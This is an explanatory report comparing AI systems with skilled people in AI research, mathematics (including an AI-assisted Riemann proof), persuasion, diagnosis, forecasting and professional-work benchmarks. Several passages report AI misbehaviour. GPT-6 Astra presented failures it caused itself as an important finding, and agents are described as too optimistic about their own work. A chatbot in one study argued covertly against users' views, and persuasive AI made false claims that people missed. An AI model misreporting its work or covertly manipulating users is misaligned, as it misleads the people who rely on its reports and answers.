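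The two explanations can also overlap, because a company that buys more agent time is both increasing its inputs and using more AI. At OpenAI, agents ran for 11 times as many hours per researcher in October as in May. If the economists count this kind of spending as an input, some of what they credit to inputs is what METR credits to AI. Separating the two would require comparing periods or teams with similar budgets but different use of agents, and neither company has published such a comparison.

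Anthropic's staff report far larger gains for themselves. In informal Slack polls and in interviews, people using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that.

METR calls these answers challenging to interpret, and it has good reasons to give them little weight. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. In survey research published the same month, METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had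 slowed them down.

A twelvefold speedup on some tasks could amount to only about a doubling overall. If AI does the tasks that used to take 60% of a researcher's week 12 times faster, and the rest take as long as before, the same work takes 45% of the time (0.4 + 0.6/12), so the researcher is 2.2 times as fast overall.

A survey of 101 people at OpenAI suggests a smaller number. Respondents said what they would give up to keep the leading coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, assuming that output rises in proportion to headcount. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, but respondents had to weigh the agents against something else they want.

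Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. The argument assumes that a line of code is as valuable and as concise as it used to be, and the company studies in the previous section give reasons to doubt this.

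### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

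Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument for hiding the methods that work, but it is less clear that it justifies hiding evidence about whether progress will hit a bottleneck. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible and contrasts them with OpenAI's monthly figures. McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

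In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

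METR's assessment also has weaknesses. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the member's work. METR notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, so METR reached no conclusion on that split.

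## Mathematics, persuasion, diagnosis and forecasting

Software could be a special case, because AI companies write a lot of it, train their models heavily on it and can check the results with tests. Researchers have also compared AI systems with skilled people at proving theorems, persuading people, diagnosing illness and predicting world events. The results vary much more than they do in programming.

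### Olympiad problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school pupils six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours, with up to seven points for each proof. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six within the same time limits, writing their proofs in English. Both scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, while three former medallists marked OpenAI's at the company's request.

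About a tenth of the 630 pupils won gold that year, and five had perfect scores. The two systems were level with the lowest-scoring gold medallists and behind the best contestants. Other systems wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The Lean project's timeline lists a gold for Aristotle, from the start-up Harmonic, and a silver for Seed Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

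Olympiads, like programming contests, only use problems that somebody has already solved, and a talented teenager can solve one in an hour or two.

### Open problems

An AI system that solves an open mathematical problem has done better than everyone who tried it before. AI systems began solving minor open problems in 2025. In December, the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt credited GPT-5 with solving one unaided, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. In his paper, Schmitt labels every paragraph as written by a person or by AI.

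Much bigger results followed in 2026. These are some of the main ones, mostly from the timeline in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*:

| Date | Result | Announced by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart | OpenAI |
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow always behave smoothly | OpenAI |
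| 6 October | Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis | OpenAI |
| October | 706 results released together | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude |

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven Millennium problems, which include Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. People were close behind OpenAI on Navier–Stokes. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted about progress he had made with Alpöge on the same problem, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's.

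A count of solved problems gives no success rate, because it leaves out the problems that a system tried and failed to solve. The 706 results could come from a thousand attempts or a hundred thousand. But no group of mathematicians has ever produced anything like that many significant results in a month. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* puts the number of long-standing problems solved with AI since September in the hundreds. thezvi notes that Anthropic has since added a proof that VP is not equal to VNP. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP, which remains open.

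### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for large enough s is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The same function is also a product with one factor for each prime number, so it carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers where the sum no longer works. The extended function equals zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of 1/2.

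This controls how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error for numbers up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 here. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis only requires the real parts to stay below some fixed number less than 1, so it allows larger errors.

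As late as 12 August, Howlett had to explain in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof 100 days later. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search towards certain approaches while the model proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Near the end Claude was well ahead of him. Alpöge credits the model with a step that sets the length of a chain of "theta lifts", a tool from number theory, to the square root of a quantity X, as IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reported. He admits to knowing little of some of the mathematics in the proof, and Mint's *Two separate maths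 groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a similar admission about the "massive neighbourhood" around it.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a New York Times article quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. That seems a fair division of the credit. Alpöge, a number theorist, chose the direction, and nobody has shown that Claude would have reached the result from the problem statement alone. It is equally unlikely that Alpöge would have reached it in six weeks without Claude.

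A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. On the same day, the independent mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete 900-page draft of a proof he had worked on for almost 12 years. It takes a completely different approach from the AI-assisted proof. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the draft credible and without major gaps. If it holds up, people could prove the hypothesis without AI, and the AI-assisted proof is better evidence of AI's speed than of an ability people lack.

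### How a computer checks the proof

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean without an ordinary paper. A Lean proof must justify every step by a rule of logic, a definition or an earlier theorem. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the author writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, gives m + n as half of the sum, and cites the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, then confirms that each step follows.

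The weak point is the statement. As the Oxford mathematician James Maynard warned at the time, a checker can confirm a perfectly valid proof of the wrong theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result a day after its release, on four grounds:

1. The statement is the one in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics, and experts in number theory had already vetted it.
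2. Dozens of people compiled the files without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of these come with proofs of their own that they can't accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound.

A correct proof can still be hard to understand. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, and Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Much of the proof's length was padding. By 25 November a team at Anthropic, again using Claude, had cut the code to about 76,000 lines and made a more readable version of about 300,000, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis*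 (2026) reported. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shorter version and found no errors. He is also writing an account for mathematicians with help from three companies' models, which had reached 265 pages and still had gaps.

It is too early to know whether the proof contains new ideas. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof combined many things people had already toyed with, but that the Riemann proof looked very different at first glance.

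### Persuasion

Researchers have to measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after hearing an argument, because no program can check whether it persuades. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used this method in 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

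In the first three of the four experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, and software then matched them at random with a person or an AI model. The two exchanged typed messages for a median of 14 minutes, and then the participant rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the effect is the difference from that group. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

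To find strong human opponents, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and 19 professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. They offered prizes of up to £1,000.

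| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from the tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues sent 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, and their choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
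| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their scores rose by only one point, which could be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average.

The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to +1.6). It made about 37 factual claims per conversation without the limits and 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a claim was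 false.

Comparing people with a slowed-down AI is the fairer test of rhetorical skill, and on that test AI only matches the best people. But the unconstrained result is the relevant one for a campaign choosing between canvassers and chatbots, since the campaign would have no reason to slow a chatbot down.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser, then decided how much of a real £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, although giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received was a small decision.

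Most of the effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. There was no detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

The format also helped the AI. The canvassers and debaters typed to strangers, with copy and paste disabled, and couldn't start writing while the other person typed. People may do better face to face, or with an audience that already trusts them.

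### Persuasion outside the laboratory

Participants in paid studies have agreed to listen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that agreement. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

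The covert chatbot differed in two ways, because it hid its purpose and had to wait for users to raise the subject. Its small effect may therefore come mostly from a lack of opportunity to persuade. Either way, a company could expect a similar effect if it slipped arguments on one issue into a general-purpose chatbot.

The open conversation's large effect shrinks when users know the chatbot's aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants who first saw a card disclosing the chatbot's intent to persuade them and its exact instructions changed their views less on all 60 issues tested. A label had only a small effect.

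Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the US midterm elections and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans did worse than the polls had predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied. Even if every voter who replied had moved by the full 12.9 points from the laboratory, the average shift among everyone texted would have been only 0.2 points (0.017 × 12.9).

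The election result is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons and an AI-made video is not a conversation. The response rate is more informative, because the main obstacle is reaching people, as it is for human campaigners. Simon's *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) likewise doubts that AI's ability to persuade will easily become influence. Still, most campaign material doesn't persuade much either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least.

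### Diagnosis

Most comparisons with physicians use written cases, where someone has already examined the patient and recorded the facts. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a more realistic test built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the AI starts with a short description, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3, got about 80% right, while 21 experienced physicians averaged 20%.

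That fourfold gap is partly due to the test conditions. The physicians were generalists who couldn't look anything up, and a journal picks such cases because they are unusual. A hospital doctor with the same patient would search the literature and ask a specialist.

Other studies come closer to a consultation. Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, had Google's AMIE system and 20 primary care doctors interview actors playing patients, across 159 scenarios. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. But the interviews took place by text chat, which suits a language model and is unusual for doctors.

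Brodeur and colleagues, in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of fewer than 80 real patients at a Boston emergency department. Using only the information available on arrival, o1 gave the right diagnosis or something very close about two-thirds of the time, compared with roughly half for two senior physicians. This is good evidence, but the sample is small, and the model worked from notes written by hospital staff and did not treat any patients.

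Doctors working with AI don't always do better than doctors alone. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors with access apparently overruled it when it was right, or used it like a search engine. A second trial by the same researchers, on treatment decisions, found a real gain of 6.5 points from AI help, and the AI alone did about as well as the doctors using it.

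The largest study of live patients, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), tested clinicians working with AI, not AI alone. It covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an OpenAI model warned some clinicians about possible mistakes. The clinicians made every decision. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with AI. Patients of those clinicians did not report feeling significantly better than other patients. OpenAI took part in the study.

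Patients who consult a chatbot themselves may get much less from it. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2025) with 1,298 members of the British public, the models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of scenarios. People using the same models identified one in under 35%, no better than a control group, partly because they left out symptoms or misread the answers.

Every model in these studies is more than a year old. Current models are surely better at written cases, but that wouldn't help when a patient forgets to mention a symptom, and an AI working alone can't examine anyone.

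### Forecasting

Forecasters give probabilities, so one forecast can rarely be right or wrong by itself. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters on four questions:

| Outcome | Cautious forecast | Score | Bold forecast | Score |
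|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happened | 60% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Did not happen | 40% | 0.16 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Happened | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.16 | | 0.20 |

The bold forecaster was nearly perfect three times and still lost, because the score punishes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is q, the expected score for a forecast of p is

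q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is luck that no forecaster can remove, and the first is smallest when p equals q.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, scores AI models this way on questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in the training data. It compares them with superforecasters, people who have repeatedly finished near the top of forecasting tournaments. In the institute's October 2025 update, the superforecasters scored 0.081 after adjustment for question difficulty, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. That is roughly the difference between a well-calibrated forecaster who is 91% sure of every answer and one who is 89% sure.

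People therefore led by a small margin. The human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, so comparing them with model forecasts on later questions depends on the adjustment. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 is several generations behind the current leading models, which may well have caught up with people by now.

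In summer 2025 an AI system from the start-up Mantic placed eighth among more than 500 entrants in a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. It beat nearly all the human entrants, though few of them were professional forecasters.

Superforecasters also get forecasts wrong. Understanding AI reported that after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, the institute asked a group of them whether another Millennium problem would be solved before the end of 2026, and they gave it a 10% chance. The Riemann proof gives that forecast a Brier score of 0.81. One such miss doesn't show poor judgement, since events with a true probability of 10% should happen one time in ten.

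### Which lead has the best evidence

The evidence is strongest in mathematics, because the proofs are certain and the whole profession had failed to solve the problems, not just a few dozen paid participants. Few mathematicians could now compete with colleagues who use these systems. It is less clear that the systems outperform mathematicians on their own, because in the best-documented case a skilled mathematician steered the model.

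The persuasion comparison is better designed, with random assignment, real experts and an AI acting without human help. Persuasion ranks second because the AI's lead applies to text conversations with people who have agreed to take part, and most of that lead disappears within months.

The evidence that AI outperforms doctors at diagnosis is strong for written cases and limited elsewhere. Doctors did badly on the written cases partly because the studies didn't let them use their usual resources. No large trial has shown that an AI working alone treats live patients better than a physician does.

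Forecasting comes last because the best human forecasters were still ahead of AI systems in the institute's 2025 comparison. That could change quickly. Forecasts are easy to score once the events have happened, so a new round with today's models and a fresh panel of superforecasters would show within months whether people still lead.

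## Complete assignments from other professions

A diagnosis or a forecast is one step in somebody's work, but clients usually pay for a finished product, such as a legal memo, financial model, floor plan or research report. Making one takes many steps, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. GPT-5 scored 38.8% and 1.7% on two large benchmarks that compare AI systems with professionals on finished products.

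### Consultants with GPT-4

Before AI systems could finish such assignments alone, researchers tested them as assistants. In the best-known experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly gave some of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants access to GPT-4 (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2023).

About half of the consultants worked on 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing a product for a neglected market. Those with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated more than 40% higher. The rest were given a business case that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong. The case came with a spreadsheet that looked complete, but the interview notes contained details that changed the answer. Of the consultants without AI, 84% solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those with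 AI.

A current model would probably solve that case. The result is still useful because most of the consultants who relied on GPT-4 didn't notice that it couldn't do the task. The programmers in METR's study also misjudged how much AI was helping them.

### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, directly compares AI models' finished work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, including compliance officers, film editors and real estate brokers. The occupations come from the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work, and OpenAI has published 220 of them.

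Each task consists of a request, any files needed to carry it out, and the finished product that the professional made. An AI model gets the same request and files and makes its own version. Another expert from that occupation then compares the two versions without knowing which is which, and either picks the better one or calls them equally good. The main score is:

win-or-tie rate = (AI wins + ties) / all comparisons

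OpenAI treats a win-or-tie rate of 50% as the level at which AI matches the experts. That threshold is slightly too low, because ties count in the AI's favour. If two equally good professionals tied on 20% of tasks and each won 40%, both would have a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

In the first results, from autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did as well as or better than an expert on 47.6% of tasks, GPT-5 on 38.8% and GPT-4o on 12.4%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* describes these figures as wins only, but they include ties. OpenAI reported about 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Even if a fifth of the comparisons were ties, both models beat the experts more often than they lost to them.

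OpenAI now also uses an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranks models on the original tasks with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Claude Opus 5.5 leads its *GDPval-AA v2.1* ranking with 1,866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means winning about 51% of direct comparisons. The ratings compare models with each other and don't measure how much of a model's work matches a professional's.

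Newer models don't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, so it should lose about 56% of direct comparisons between the two. GPT-6 Astra may have stopped too early, since it took only 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Opus 5.

### What a 70% rate would save

Suppose a company needs 100 reports, and each takes an expert 140 minutes, about the median for a GDPval task. Compared with the expert's reports, an AI system's are better in 45 cases, as good in 25 and worse in 30, so its win-or-tie rate is 70%. The company doesn't know in advance which 30 will be worse, so it can't give the AI only the other 70, and someone has to read all 100.

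| | Hours |
|---|---|
| Experts write all 100 reports | 233 |
| AI writes them, and experts review each one for 40 minutes | 67 |
| Experts rewrite the 30 worse ones | 70 |
| Total with AI | 137 |

The company saves 41% of the experts' time, assuming the reviewers catch every serious mistake. If they miss three that experts would not have made, and each takes 40 hours to fix, the total rises to 257 hours, which is more than the work would have taken without AI.

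The 70% rate can also understate how useful the models are. A report that loses the comparison may still be good enough to send, and correcting it may be much quicker than rewriting it. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that models working under human oversight could do GDPval tasks faster and more cheaply than experts alone.

The rate also leaves out work done before the request, such as finding out what the client needs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in GDPval and similar benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained (*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

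### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from work freelancers had already done for pay. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the website Upwork and include 3D design, architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The benchmark excludes physical work, jobs that involve dealing directly with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to appear.

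The AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three reviewers then compare its product with the freelancer's and decide whether it fulfils the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The freelancers' own products pass by definition, as the human fixes do in SWE-bench.

Scale AI reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed at first, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two reviewers who each rejected a random 97.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time.

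When the benchmark launched, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The work was poor in 45.6% of failures and incomplete in 35.7%, with missing files or videos cut short. Some projects failed in more than one way. The successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports and data retrieval.

Claude Fable 5 completed 38 projects, or 15.8%, in July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, from before reviewers had assessed all the projects. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 have come out since, so the best current agent would probably score higher.

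Better models account for only part of the rise. In July the agents worked on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent criticised each draft before the final version. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this criticism improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. The spending limit per project had also risen from $30 to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5.

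The failed projects add to the cost of each success. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 limit on every project, the 38 successes would have cost about $950 each, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer's project. The actual cost was probably lower, since the Center set the limits so that most projects would finish within them. But a client would also have to pay someone to identify the 38 good projects.

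One project requires a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a scanned plan, photographs and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. Another project requires a new version of a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but its prongs were still too crude for professional work. The Center judged that no client would have accepted Fable 5's work on either project as finished.

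### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Past projects by freelancers |
| Median human time | 2.34 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Typical products | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Also 3D models, technical drawings, video and audio |
| Who judges | Experts who don't know which version is the AI's | Reviewers who know which version is the freelancer's |
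| GPT-5's score | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| A leading model's score in 2026 | 83.0% (GPT-5.4, March) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July) |

Length probably explains little of the gap, even though the freelance projects took people about five times as long. In the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, and if anything did slightly better. They took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music or test a game by playing it, which a skilled person does quickly.

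*GDPWorks*, a set of 83 more tasks in the style of GDPval, could help to settle this. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reports that these tasks have a median length of four hours and a median of six input files, compared with a median of one file in GDPval. The paper's own results use only the 220 original GDPval tasks.

File type matters more. An agent can write a memo or fill in a spreadsheet through commands alone, but for a 3D model or an animation it often has to use a program made for people, look at the result and notice when something is wrong. Agents are still weak at this, and most of the projects they completed at launch were of kinds that need little of it.

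The scoring also differs. An expert comparing two memos can prefer the AI's despite an omission if the other memo has worse faults. A freelance project usually fails if even one file is missing. Strict pass marks lower scores on many tests of professional work. If an assignment has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it meets all 20 only 36% of the time. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 professional tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon earns 77.4% of the available credit but fully passes only 45.9% of the tasks.

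Even the models of autumn 2026 score low on other tests with demanding standards. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports results on 206 difficult tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Both lost points on some biology and cybersecurity tasks because of safety restrictions. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* has 50 tax assignments with 1,789 files, and an attempt passes if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, 10.8%. Both tests score models against a marking scheme and don't compare them with people.

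Tests also differ in how they penalize serious errors. In GDPval's win-or-tie rate, a memo that loses because of clumsy formatting counts the same as one that loses because its advice would have led the client to break the law. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives zero to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passes more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on that test.

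The reviewers of the freelance projects may also be harder on AI because they know which product is the original. It is hard to say how much this matters without a blind comparison of the same projects, and even then reviewers could often recognise the AI's version.

Replacing the human reviewers with an AI judge would not help. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on four earlier agents. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people had passed 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. An AI judge that can't operate 3D software also can't open the bathroom model and discover that the picture is fake. The Center's judge ranked the AI models almost correctly, though, so it could still help track which one is ahead.

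### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, where its staff know what they would accept from a colleague. In a small first test, described in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (early 2026), the researcher Anson Ho gave AI systems some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. One task was to move an article from a Google document to Epoch's newsletter and website. The agent moved part of it but made a mess of the footnotes.

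Epoch then collected more of the tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff mark the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in October that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They stress that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because models may meet the easy criteria first. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for changes.

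Work that earns a high partial score can still be of little use. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however good the rest was.

In the next round, in November, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 led with about 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's capabilities index. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble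 picking out the key findings.

The "no task" result is partly due to how Epoch maintains its list. Hong and colleagues had already removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If that task had stayed on the list, the best models would have passed at least one. The test is also small, and Epoch is a research organisation, so the results may not apply to an accountancy firm.

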